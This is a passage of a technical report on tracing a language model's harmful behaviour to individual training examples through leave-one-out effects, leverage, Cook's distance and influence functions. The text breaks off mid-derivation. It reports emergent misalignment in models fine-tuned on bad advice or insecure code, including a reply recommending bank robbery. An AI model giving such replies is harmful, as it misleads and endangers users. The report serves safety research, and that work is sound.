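# Leverage and leave-one-out influence as a way to trace harmful model behaviour to individual training examples

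## What it means to trace a behaviour to a training example

Training data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples are responsible for something a machine learning model does. Statisticians have asked a version of this question about fitted lines since at least the 1970s. With language models it has become a safety question, because a model can learn harmful behaviour from data that nobody expected to cause it.

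In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) took OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and trained it further on 5,900 short exchanges in which someone asks for career advice and gets bad advice. In one exchange, a landscaper hoping to move into interior design is told to avoid all formal education and watch home renovation shows for six months. Before and after this training, the team asked the model 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and whether it is fine to go scuba diving without training. A second language model, used as a judge, rated fewer than 5% of the replies as misaligned before the extra training and about 45% afterwards. Tracing this behaviour to its source means finding which of the 5,900 examples caused the increase.

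Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) credits its discovery to Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and got malicious replies to unrelated prompts. Wang's team reproduced the effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 user queries in each of eight domains, with correct and incorrect answers (the career examples come from this dataset). When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank. Models trained on the correct answers did not behave this way. The harmful behaviour therefore comes from the content of the incorrect answers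 rather than from fine-tuning itself, but this comparison doesn't show which of the thousands of incorrect answers are responsible.

### Deleting one example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, make the question precise with a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change if it had never had this training point? Some notation helps. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, two for a straight line and seven billion for OLMo 3 7B. The loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on training example $i$, and training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the sum of the losses as small as possible. Write $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters that training would find without example $i$, and $\phi(\theta)$ for the behaviour of interest, expressed as one number. That number is the query. The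 leave-one-out effect of example $i$ is then

$$\Delta_i = \phi(\hat\theta_{-i}) - \phi(\hat\theta),$$

the value after deletion minus the value before. If $\phi$ measures harmfulness, an example that promotes harm has a negative effect, since the model gets better without it.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, give a miniature with four second-hand chairs, where the task is to predict height from weight. The best line has a slope of about 5.1 cm per kilogram and an intercept of about 44 cm, so it predicts 95.2 cm for a new chair of 10 kg. Let that prediction be the query. With four chairs it is no trouble to delete each in turn and refit:

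| Chair | Residual in the full fit | Leave-one-out effect on the 10 kg prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg, 60 cm | +0.4 cm | +4.8 cm |
| 8.5 kg, 85 cm | −2.6 cm | +1.2 cm |
| 9 kg, 90 cm | −0.1 cm | +0.1 cm |
| 9.5 kg, 95 cm | +2.3 cm | −1.7 cm |

The residual is the target minus the model's prediction. The small chair has one of the smallest residuals but by far the largest effect. The way the line changes when a chair is removed explains why.

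The loss on each chair is half its squared residual, and the gradient of that loss lists how fast it changes as each parameter increases. For the 9.5 kg chair the entries are −22 for the slope and −2.3 for the intercept, so raising either would fit this chair better. At the best line the four chairs' gradients sum to zero. If one chair is deleted, the other three gradients no longer sum to zero, and the line moves until they do. How far it moves depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters leave their best values. If the line pivots about the average chair, the curvature in the direction of the slope is 27.5 with all four chairs and 0.5 without the small one. The small chair's gradient was small, but the chair supplied nearly all of this curvature, so deleting it changes the slope from 5.1 to 10.

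### Choosing the number

Whether a training example is influential depends on the query. Removing the small chair raised the earlier prediction by 4.8 cm, but it lowers the prediction for a new 8 kg chair by 5.0 cm and changes the prediction for a 9 kg chair by barely a millimetre.

For a language model the obvious number is the share of harmful replies, and it is an awkward one. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten replies to each of their 44 questions, so the measured share moves in steps of one reply in 440, and a small change to the parameters may not move it at all. It also has no useful gradient. Log-probabilities are better behaved: hold a reply fixed, and the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it varies smoothly with the parameters. The judge gave each reply a score from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned), and the team weighted the replies by those scores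 after subtracting the average for the question. Leaving out details of scaling, and with the sign set so that higher means more harmful, the query is

$$\phi(\theta) = \sum_{q}\sum_{k} (\bar s_q - s_{qk})\,\log p_\theta(\text{reply } k \mid \text{question } q),$$

where $s_{qk}$ is the score of reply $k$ to question $q$ and $\bar s_q$ the average for that question.

Because the subtraction gives harmful and harmless replies opposite signs, whatever they have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, tends to cancel. A query built from harmful replies alone would also credit examples that merely taught the model to write advice. The choice of query also mattered in the grammar and factual knowledge results in *Under the Influence* (2026), where a plain word-overlap search did substantially better when the query was the correct sentence alone than when it was the contrast between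 a correct and an incorrect sentence. A comparison of attribution methods can therefore depend on the query as well as on the methods.

A smooth query is still a proxy for harmful behaviour. It measures the probability of replies the model has already given, so deleting a training example could lower that probability while the model produces other harmful replies instead.

### Why not simply retrain

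One fine-tuning run takes little compute by the standards of the field, partly because most people no longer adjust all the parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The layer then computes with $W_0 + BA$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 32, the number of trainable parameters falls from 16.8 million to about 262,000. On GPT-3, the method reduced the number of trainable parameters by up to a factor of 10,000. The bad-advice models used adapters of rank 32, and a gradient for such a model needs entries only for the adapter's parameters.

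Even so, $n$ examples need $n$ retrainings, and here $n$ is 5,900. The larger obstacle is that two trainings on the same data do not give the same model, because adapters start from random values and the examples arrive in random order. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that in short image-classifier trainings, two networks that initially differed only slightly, in a single weight, disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of their predictions after training.

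If the 5,900 examples contributed equally to the rise of about 40 percentage points, each would account for less than 0.007 points, while a single reply out of 440 changes the measured rate by 0.23 points. The examples don't really contribute equally, but the average gives a sense of scale. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each version of the dataset they compared, using four initialisations and three orderings, and those versions differed by large portions of the data. Training 12 models for every single-example deletion would take 70,800 training runs, and the results would very likely still be too noisy.

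Measurements on small networks support this. Karthikeyan and Søgaard computed leave-one-out effects for about a thousand training images twice, changing only the random initialisation. The rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.037 on one dataset of handwritten characters and 0.004 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of each training image on each test image stood out from the noise between runs. The average p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if deleting the image did nothing, was 0.33 for a set of 150 digits and 0.69 for 500 photographs; the usual threshold is 0.05. Keeping the starting weights fixed and varying only the order of the data lowered the p-value for the digits to 0.025. But it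 was still 0.79 for a LoRA-tuned vision transformer, the study's closest model to a fine-tuned language model. These datasets are tiny, and a high p-value means only that about ten runs could not detect an effect; there may still be one. Some pairs of images did show stable effects, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for those.

What, then, should $\Delta_i$ mean when training is random? One reading averages over runs:

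$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi(\hat\theta_{-i})] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(\hat\theta)].$$

This describes the training procedure, not any particular model. It can also miss some effects of deleting an example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a small regression problem in which deleting one point shifts the average prediction only modestly but makes the predictions vary far more from run to run.

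The other reading concerns the model one actually has, and is probably the more natural one for someone investigating a particular harmful model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the error of any attribution method into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from the randomness of training, which the data cannot explain. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second part by fixing the initialisation and the data order, so that only changes to the data can make a difference. But deleting an example is a small disturbance, and if training magnifies small disturbances as it did with the single altered weight, the effect of the deletion is well defined but almost unpredictable. They therefore restrict their method to training procedures that respond smoothly to changes in how heavily an example is weighted.

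Researchers who want to check an attribution method usually avoid single deletions and remove many examples at once, which makes the change large enough to see. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define it, building on *Datamodels* (2022), which predicted the results of training on random subsets of the data. Draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, train a model on each, and record the query. The method under test makes its own prediction for each subset by adding up its estimated effects $\hat\Delta_i$ for the examples left out:

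$$\hat\phi(S_j) = \phi(\hat\theta) + \sum_{i \notin S_j} \hat\Delta_i .$$

The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded values. It ignores scale, so a method is not penalised if all its estimates are ten times too large. Because the score tests sums of estimates, a decent score does not guarantee that the estimate for any one example is right.

### Causing and resembling

Searching the training data for examples that resemble the harmful reply takes much less computation and also produces a list of candidates. Word-overlap search, as *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) describes it, treats each example as a bag of words and scores it by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. This search doesn't use the model, so it would return the same list for a model that had learned nothing from the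 data. Other searches compare the model's internal representations of the training example and the harmful reply. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses one of these and labels the result "Similarity not causation".

Koh and Liang show that a training example's influence can differ greatly from its similarity to the test example, using a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. For one test image of a 7, they found training images, also 7s, whose deletion would make the classifier more confident of the right answer. By the model's measure, these 7s were very different from the test image. Comparing pixels cannot find such cases because pixel values are never negative, so every training image with the same label as the test image is scored as helpful.

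In language models, the passages that state a fact can differ from those that most influence the model's answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that one extra training step on passages that state a fact raises the probability of the right answer much less than a step on the passages its gradient-based method selects, many of which do not state the fact. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a similar split for OLMo 3 7B. Representation search found texts that a judge model rated as more relevant than those from an established gradient method, but they did not necessarily affect the model's behaviour. Both papers measure influence by adding a step at the end of training rather than deleting examples, which probably favours gradient-based methods. Park and colleagues used retraining instead and reached much the same conclusion, that similarity measures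 often find convincing-looking examples but fail to predict what happens when the data changes.

Resemblance is even less useful than usual for the career advice data, because all 5,900 examples are bad career advice and few of them look like a question about scuba diving.

An example can contribute to a behaviour even if its leave-one-out effect is near zero, because other examples may produce the same behaviour when it is removed. For this reason, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates removing the effect of particular examples from removing the behaviour they represent.

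The chair example needed no refitting because, in linear regression, the exact effect of deleting each example can be calculated from a single fit. The calculation uses the example's residual and its leverage, which is how far its fitted value moves when its own target moves by one unit. This report examines whether a similar formula works for neural networks, with gradients in place of chair weights. If it does, one trained model and some linear algebra could replace the 70,800 retrainings.

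## The exact formula in linear regression, and why leverage is not influence

Linear regression predicts each target as a weighted sum of the example's inputs, with the weights chosen to fit the training data. Because the squared-error loss is quadratic in the weights, one matrix calculation gives the best fit, and a simple correction gives the new fit after removing any one example. The formula for that correction shows how leverage contributes to an example's effect and what else a large effect requires.

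### The hat matrix

Let $x_i$ be the column of inputs for example $i$, with $p$ entries, one for each parameter. For a line with an intercept, $p$ is 2 and the entries are the number 1 and the example's position on the horizontal axis. Stack the inputs of all $n$ examples as the rows of a matrix $X$, the design matrix, and the targets in a column $y$. The loss, summed over examples, is half the squared residuals, and its Hessian is $X^\top X$. Provided that this matrix has an inverse, the loss is smallest at

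$$\hat\theta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

The fitted values are the predictions that this solution makes for the training examples themselves:

$$\hat y = X\hat\theta = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

$H$ is the hat matrix. According to Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, the name comes from the statistician John Tukey; multiplying $y$ by $H$ puts the hat on it. The entry $h_{ij}$ says how far the fitted value of example $i$ moves when the target of example $j$ moves by one unit. The diagonal entry

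$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$$

is the leverage of example $i$, the effect of its target on its own fitted value. No target appears in this formula. Leverage depends only on the inputs, so it is the same whether an example's target is right or wildly wrong.

For a line with an intercept, the entries of $H$ have a simple form. Writing $u_i$ for the horizontal position of example $i$ and $\bar u$ for the average position,

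$$h_{ij} = \frac1n + \frac{(u_i-\bar u)(u_j-\bar u)}{\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)^2}.$$

Five points at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have an average position of 4, and their squared distances from it add up to 50. The point at 4 has leverage 1/5 + 0/50 = 0.20, and the point at 10 has leverage 1/5 + 36/50 = 0.92. The points at 1, 2 and 3 have leverages of 0.38, 0.28 and 0.22. Raising the target of the point at 10 by one unit raises the fitted line there by 0.92. The same change at 4 raises the line there by only 0.20, because its height there depends more on the other points.

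These five leverages add up to 2, the number of parameters, and none of them lies outside the range from 0 to 1. Both facts hold in general. $H$ projects $y$ onto the set of fitted values that the model can produce, and projecting a second time changes nothing, so $H^2 = H$. $H$ is also symmetric. Reading off the $i$-th diagonal entry of $H^2 = H$ gives

$$h_i = \sum_j h_{ij}^2 = h_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}h_{ij}^2 .$$

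The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so $h_i$ cannot be negative. And $h_i$ is at least as large as its own square, so it cannot exceed 1. For the sum, use the fact that the trace of a matrix product (the sum of its diagonal entries) stays the same when the last factor moves to the front:

$$\sum_i h_i = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\big) = \operatorname{tr}\!\big((X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X\big) = \operatorname{tr}(I_p) = p .$$

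The average leverage is therefore $p/n$, and Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any example with more than twice that. In the five-point dataset the threshold is 0.8, and only the point at 10 exceeds it. If an example has leverage 1, the maximum, the model fits its target exactly, whatever the target is, and in effect uses one parameter for that example alone.

With two or three inputs, an example can have high leverage without looking extreme on any single one. Hoaglin and Welsch use data on ten wooden beams to predict strength from specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 has a specific gravity of 0.441, and two other beams have lower values. Its moisture content of 8.9 is also unremarkable. But the other beams with low specific gravity are all fairly moist and beam 4 is dry, so its leverage is 0.604, the largest of the ten and just above the threshold of 0.6. With many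 inputs, nobody can find such combinations by looking at plots, which was one of the original reasons for computing leverages.

### Deleting an example without refitting

Deleting example $i$ removes one row from $X$ and one entry from $y$. The matrix $X^\top X$ becomes $X^\top X - x_ix_i^\top$, and $X^\top y$ becomes $X^\top y - x_iy_i$. The hard part of refitting is inverting the new matrix. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives that inverse from the old one:

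$$(X^\top X - x_ix_i^\top)^{-1} = (X^\top X)^{-1} + \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_ix_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}}{1-h_i}.$$

To check it, multiply the right-hand side by $X^\top X - x_ix_i^\top$. The result is the identity matrix plus $x_ix_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}$ times

$$\frac{1}{1-h_i} - 1 - \frac{h_i}{1-h_i},$$

which is zero. Now multiply the new inverse by $X^\top y - x_iy_i$. Since $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$ is $\hat\theta$ and $x_i^\top\hat\theta$ is the fitted value $\hat y_i$,

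$$\hat\theta_{-i} = \hat\theta - (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,y_i + (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,\frac{\hat y_i - h_iy_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Put the last two terms over the common denominator. The terms in $h_iy_i$ cancel and leave $\hat y_i - y_i$, which is minus the residual $e_i$:

$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta = -(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

This is the leave-one-out identity. It is exact, and everything on the right comes from the fit to the full data. One regression is therefore enough to measure the effect of every deletion, although Cook (1977) remarked in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* that this seems at first to need $n+1$.

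Two consequences matter more for attribution than the change in the coefficients. The first concerns the deleted example itself. Its left-out residual is its target minus the prediction of a model that never saw it, and multiplying the identity by $x_i^\top$ gives

$$y_i - x_i^\top\hat\theta_{-i} = e_i + \frac{h_ie_i}{1-h_i} = \frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The other concerns the prediction for a new input $x_*$. When that prediction is the query, the leave-one-out effect is

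$$\Delta_i = x_*^\top\hat\theta_{-i} - x_*^\top\hat\theta = -x_*^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

If the five points have targets 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15, the first four lie exactly on the line where target equals position, and the last lies 5 above it. The best line through all five has slope 1.6 and predicts 14.6 at position 10, so the last point's residual is only 0.4, half that of the point at 1. But its left-out residual is 0.4/0.08 = 5, and deleting it moves the prediction at 10 by −0.92 × 5 = −4.6, from 14.6 to 10. Refitting the line to the other four points gives the same values.

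Liang's course notes on regression give a shorter argument for the $1-h_i$ term. The argument keeps all $n$ examples but replaces the target of example $i$ with the value that the model fitted to the other examples predicts for it. That model minimises the squared error on the other examples and passes exactly through the new target, so it is also the best fit to the altered data. Deleting an example therefore has the same effect on the fit as subtracting its left-out residual from its target. Because the inputs are unchanged, so is the hat matrix, and the fitted value at example $i$ moves $h_i$ times as far as the target. In the example, moving the last target from 15 to 10 lowers the line there by 0.92 × 5. The left-out residual must then equal the residual $e_i$ plus $h_i$ times the left-out residual, and solving for it gives $e_i/(1-h_i)$.

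This also explains why the training residual of a high-leverage example is a poor guide to whether the example fits in with the rest. The example pulls the model towards itself, which shrinks its residual. At leverage 0.92, the residual is only 8% of the error the model would make on that example if fitted without it.

The factor $1-h_i$ also measures how much of the curvature remains after example $i$ is deleted. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, prove that the deletion multiplies the determinant of $X^\top X$ by exactly $1-h_i$. For the second-hand chairs, that determinant is 110 with all four chairs and 1.5 without the 3 kg chair, so the small chair has leverage 1 − 1.5/110, or about 0.986. Dividing its residual of 0.4 cm by $1-h_i$ = 0.0136 gives a left-out residual of 30 cm. The line through the three larger chairs predicts a height of 30 cm for a chair that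 is 60 cm tall. If an example has leverage 1, deleting it makes the determinant zero, so the remaining data no longer determine the parameters and the formula would divide by zero.

### Ridge regression

Practitioners often add a penalty on large parameters, $\tfrac12\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, to the summed loss. This is ridge regression, and it matters for later uses of the identity because models with more parameters than examples have no unique least-squares solution without a penalty or something similar. The identity stays exact if we replace $X^\top X$ with $X^\top X + \lambda I$ everywhere, including in the definition of leverage, and each step of the proof still holds. Meijer (2010), in *Efficient approximate leave-one-out cross-validation for ridge and lasso*, started from the shortcut for ordinary linear models and found that it still worked with the penalty added.

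Welsch and Kuh treat a ridge fit as an ordinary least-squares fit to an enlarged dataset with $p$ artificial examples, each with target zero and a single nonzero input, $\sqrt\lambda$. Deleting a real example from the enlarged dataset is an ordinary least-squares deletion, so the exact leave-one-out formula also applies to ridge regression.

The artificial examples have some of the leverage, so the leverages of the real examples add up to less than $p$. The course notes *Cross-validation* give this sum as $\sum_j d_j^2/(d_j^2+\lambda)$, where the $d_j$ are the singular values of the design matrix, which measure how strongly the data vary along $p$ perpendicular directions. Each direction in which the data vary strongly still counts for nearly one parameter, while weak directions count for little.

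A point's influence can grow even as its leverage falls. In the five-point example, penalising the slope with $\lambda = 50$ and leaving the intercept free lowers the leverage of the point at 10 from 0.92 to 0.56. But the penalty also flattens the line to a slope of 0.8, so it misses that point by 5.2 instead of 0.4. The left-out residual rises from 5 to 11.8, and deleting the point changes the prediction at 10 by −6.6 instead of −4.6.

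The identity holds only if the penalty $\lambda$ stays fixed when the example is removed. Cross-validation might select a different $\lambda$ for the remaining data, and the identity does not account for that change. Software that averages the loss over examples before adding the penalty introduces a smaller discrepancy, because removing an example then changes the weight of the penalty relative to each remaining example's loss.

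### Leverage, residual and alignment

The formula for $\Delta_i$ is a product, so an example needs all of its factors to have a large effect. The residual is $e_i$. Leverage enters through $1/(1-h_i)$. The remaining factor, $x_*^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$, describes the example's alignment with the query: how far the prediction at $x_*$ moves when the target of example $i$ moves by one unit. It can be positive, negative or zero. With the targets 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15, two different queries give these effects:

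| Position | Leverage | Residual | Left-out residual | Effect on the prediction at 10 | Effect on the prediction at 7/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | +0.8 | +1.29 | +0.21 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.28 | +0.2 | +0.28 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.22 | −0.4 | −0.51 | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −1.0 | −1.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 0.92 | +0.4 | +5.00 | −4.60 | 0 |

Removing the point at 10 does not change the prediction at position 7/3. The line's slope drops sharply, from 1.6 to 1, but the old and new lines cross at that position. Moving the target of the point at 10 up or down only rotates the line around it. For this query, the example with by far the highest leverage has no effect, while the one with the lowest leverage has the second largest effect. Alignment also explains the sign in the chair example. The small chair was taller than a fit to the other three chairs would predict, yet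 deleting it raised the prediction for a 10 kg chair, because its alignment with that query is negative.

Alignment and leverage overlap. An example with long inputs, as measured by $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, has high leverage and will also tend to have a large alignment with any query. Cook separates the two with a correlation. Suppose that the inputs stay fixed and someone draws fresh noise in the targets again and again, refitting each time. The fitted value at $x_i$ and the prediction at $x_*$ both vary from draw to draw, and their correlation is

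$$\rho_{*i} = \frac{x_*^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i}{\sqrt{h_*\,h_i}}, \qquad h_* = x_*^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_* .$$

The effect of a deletion then becomes

$$\Delta_i = -\sqrt{h_*}\;\cdot\;\rho_{*i}\;\cdot\;\frac{\sqrt{h_i}}{1-h_i}\;\cdot\;e_i .$$

The first term depends only on the query, so it is the same for every training example. The second measures only alignment and lies between −1 and 1, the third is a factor that depends only on leverage, and the fourth is the residual. The leverage factor is 12.0 for the point at 10 and 0.56 for the point at 4.

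An analyst without a particular query in mind can ask how much a deletion moves the fit as a whole. Cook's answer, now called Cook's distance, adds up the squared changes in all $n$ fitted values and scales the total:

$$D_i = \frac{(\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta)^\top X^\top X\,(\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta)}{p\,s^2} = \frac{1}{p}\,t_i^2\,\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad t_i = \frac{e_i}{s\sqrt{1-h_i}} .$$

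Here $s^2$ is the sum of squared residuals divided by $n-p$, an estimate of the noise variance. The studentised residual $t_i$ is the residual divided by its own standard error. The formula has no alignment factor because the sum already covers all the training inputs.

Cook scaled the distance $D_i$ so that it could be compared with a confidence region, the set of parameter values that the data do not rule out at a given level of confidence. In an uncomplicated analysis, Cook would like the estimate to stay well inside the 10% region whichever point is deleted. In the five-point example, $D_i$ is 17.25 for the point at 10, and deleting that point moves the estimate to about the edge of the 98% region. The point at 4 has the largest residual, but its $D_i$ is only 0.23.

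Since $D_i$ multiplies a residual term by a leverage term, very different examples can have the same value. Cook illustrates this with four points with leverages 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and studentised residuals 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.20. The product $t_i^2h_i/(1-h_i)$ is 9 for all four, so deleting any one of them would move the estimate equally far. Yet the point with leverage 0.25 is a clear outlier, while the point with leverage 0.9 has an unremarkable residual.

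Cook's distance also limits how much deleting an example can change the prediction for any single query. Squaring the expression for $\Delta_i$ and dividing by $s^2h_*$, the estimated variance of the prediction, gives $\rho_{*i}^2\,pD_i$. The squared correlation cannot exceed 1, so an example with a small Cook's distance has a small effect on every prediction, relative to that prediction's standard error. A large Cook's distance does not guarantee a large effect on a given query, as position 7/3 shows.

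In the wood-beam data, beam 1 is the most influential, although it ranks second in both residual size (−0.444) and leverage (0.418). Deleting it raises its own fitted value by 0.319. Beam 4 has the highest leverage but a modest residual of −0.167, and deleting it raises its fitted value by 0.256. Beam 6 has the largest residual, 0.450, but its leverage is only 0.148, and deleting it lowers its fitted value by just 0.078.

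Beams 1 and 4 also shift the moisture coefficient in opposite directions. It is −0.27 on the full data, −0.07 without beam 1 and −0.39 without beam 4. An investigator asking why the model associates moisture with weakness would find that beam 1 strengthens the association and beam 4 reduces it. Leverage and Cook's distance would not reveal this difference, because neither has a sign.

By the mid-1980s there were many more such measures. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986) call the number "bewilderingly large" in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*. After working out how the measures relate to each other, they conclude that three of them, together with some graphs, are enough to find outliers and points that influence the fitted equation too much.

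### Three versions of the heuristic

People who use leverage as a shortcut to influence may mean any of three claims:

- **Sufficiency:** an example with high leverage has a large leave-one-out effect.
- **Necessity:** an example with a large leave-one-out effect has high leverage.
- **Ranking:** sorting examples by leverage puts the influential ones near the top on average, with exceptions in both directions.

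Evidence against one version may not count against the others, so they are worth testing separately, starting with linear regression, where the answer can be computed exactly.

High leverage is not sufficient for influence, because the example may agree with the rest of the data. If the last target in the five-point example were 10 instead of 15, all five points would lie on one line and every residual would be zero. Deleting the point at x = 10 would then change no prediction, although its leverage would still be 0.92. Course notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe such a point as only potentially influential. A high-leverage example that disagrees with the rest of the data can also have no effect on a particular query. With the original target of 15, deleting the point at x = 10 did not change the prediction at x = 7/3.

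Such a point makes the estimated slope more precise. The variance of the slope is the noise variance divided by the sum of squared distances from the average position. That sum is 50 with the point at 10 and 5 without it, so deleting the point makes the variance ten times as large without changing the estimate. Welsch and Kuh warn against setting aside all high-leverage points, since some of them are the most useful observations in the data. But a query depends only on the values of the fitted parameters, so their precision does not affect it.

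A point with low leverage can still be influential if its residual is large enough. Suppose the last point is back on the line at 10, and the point at 4 has a target of 14, which is 10 above the line through the others. Its leverage is 0.20, the lowest possible when fitting a line with an intercept to five points. The fitted line has the same slope as the line through the other four but is 2 higher, so deleting the point lowers every prediction by 2. Welsch and Kuh sketch the same situation, in which an outlier near the average position shifts the intercept but leaves the slope unchanged.

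In some datasets, every observation has the same leverage. Hoaglin and Welsch examine a table with $R$ rows and $C$ columns, one observation in each cell, where the model gives each row and each column its own effect. Every cell has leverage $(R+C-1)/RC$, which is 0.5 for a table with three rows and four columns. Any differences in how much the cells influence the fit must then come from the residuals.

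An example's effect on its own fitted value is $h_i$ times its left-out residual, which is the gap between its target and the prediction of a model fitted without it. At leverage 0.01, the example moves its own fitted value by 1% of that gap. A low-leverage example can therefore be influential only if the model fitted without it predicts its target very badly. This rules out little in ordinary regression, where targets are unbounded and the gap can be any size.

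The data with the outlier at 4 also show that an example with a large effect need not be a bad one. The other four targets lie on one line, yet deleting one of them, the point at 10, has a far greater effect than deleting the outlier. It raises the prediction at 10 from 12 to 35, because the point at 10 keeps the fitted line from following the outlier upwards. Cook's distance is 10.8 for the point at 10 and 0.4 for the outlier. The signed effects are more informative. If the concern is that the prediction at 10 is too high, the relevant examples are those whose deletion lowers it. Deleting the outlier lowers it most, by 2.0, followed by the point at 1, by 0.5. Leverage and Cook's distance are never negative, so neither can distinguish an example that promotes a behaviour from one that restrains it.

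The case for the ranking version rests on an average. Suppose that the linear model is correct and that every target contains independent noise of the same variance $\sigma^2$. The residuals are $e = (I-H)y$. The part of $y$ that the model can represent drops out, which leaves $I-H$ times the noise. Because $I-H$ is also a projection, the variance of $e_i$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_i) = \sigma^2(1-h_i).$$

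High-leverage examples thus tend to have smaller residuals, which works against the heuristic. But the sum of squared changes in the fitted values is $e_i^2h_i/(1-h_i)^2$, and the denominator more than makes up for the smaller residual:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \big(x_j^\top\hat\theta_{-i}-x_j^\top\hat\theta\big)^2\Big] = \sigma^2\,\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}.$$

This is 11.5 times the noise variance for the point at 10 and 0.25 times for the point at 4, a ratio of 46. The ratio would be 460 if the two points had residuals of the same size. So when the noise variance is the same for every point, a point with higher leverage has a larger expected effect on the fit.

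An average is a poor guide to any one dataset, though, because the squared residuals vary so much. With normally distributed noise, the point at 10 influences the fit more than the point at 4 in about 94% of datasets. For the points at 1 and 2, with leverages of 0.38 and 0.28, the one with higher leverage has more influence in only 58%. A squared normal variable typically differs from its usual size by a factor of about nine in either direction. Leverage therefore ranks examples by influence reliably only when $h_i/(1-h_i)$ varies across them by considerably more than a factor of nine.

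Cook's paper includes a regression of US employment on six economic variables for 1947 to 1962, in which leverage and influence differ. The most influential year is 1951, with a Cook's distance of 0.61, but 1962 has the highest leverage and 1956 has the largest studentised residual. The two years with the highest leverage, 1962 and 1951, are also the two most influential, in reverse order, but the years ranked third and fourth by leverage, 1948 and 1954, have Cook's distances of 0.04 and practically zero.

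Across all 16 years of the employment data, the rank correlation with Cook's distance, calculated from the published values, is about 0.23 for leverage and about 0.95 for the size of the studentised residual. The ten wood beams give similar figures, 0.36 and 0.95, though both datasets are tiny. In the employment data, $h_i/(1-h_i)$ ranges from 0.30 to 2.21, a factor of seven, while the squared studentised residuals differ by a factor of more than 900, so the residuals mostly determine the ranking by Cook's distance. Leverage would predict that ranking better, at least near the top, in a dataset with a few extreme leverages and many small ones.

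Equal noise is also a strong assumption. Leverage will rank examples better than the formula suggests if those with unusual inputs also have the least reliable targets, and worse if the bad targets belong to examples with ordinary inputs, like the outlier at 4.

The expectation above also concerns the fit as a whole. For a single prediction at $x_*$ under the same noise, the expected squared effect of deleting example $i$ is

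$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i^2] = \sigma^2\,\frac{\big(x_*^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\big)^2}{1-h_i},$$

and alignment is back in the numerator. At position 7/3 this is zero for the point at 10 and largest for the point at 1, so a ranking by leverage puts the least influential example first for that query, however many times the noise is redrawn.

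## Influence functions: from deletion to a small change of weight

The leave-one-out identity is exact because a squared-error loss has the same curvature everywhere. In a logistic regression or a neural network, the curvature changes with the parameters, and no formula gives the exact effect of a deletion. The usual substitute is an influence function, which calculates how the parameters would respond if an example counted slightly less in the training loss, then extrapolates to removing it completely.

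### Deriving the estimate

Give example $i$ a weight $w$, and let $\hat\theta(w)$ be the parameters that minimise

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\ell_j(\theta) + w\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

At $w=1$ this is the ordinary training loss, and at $w=0$ the example is gone. Whatever the weight, the gradient is zero at the minimum:

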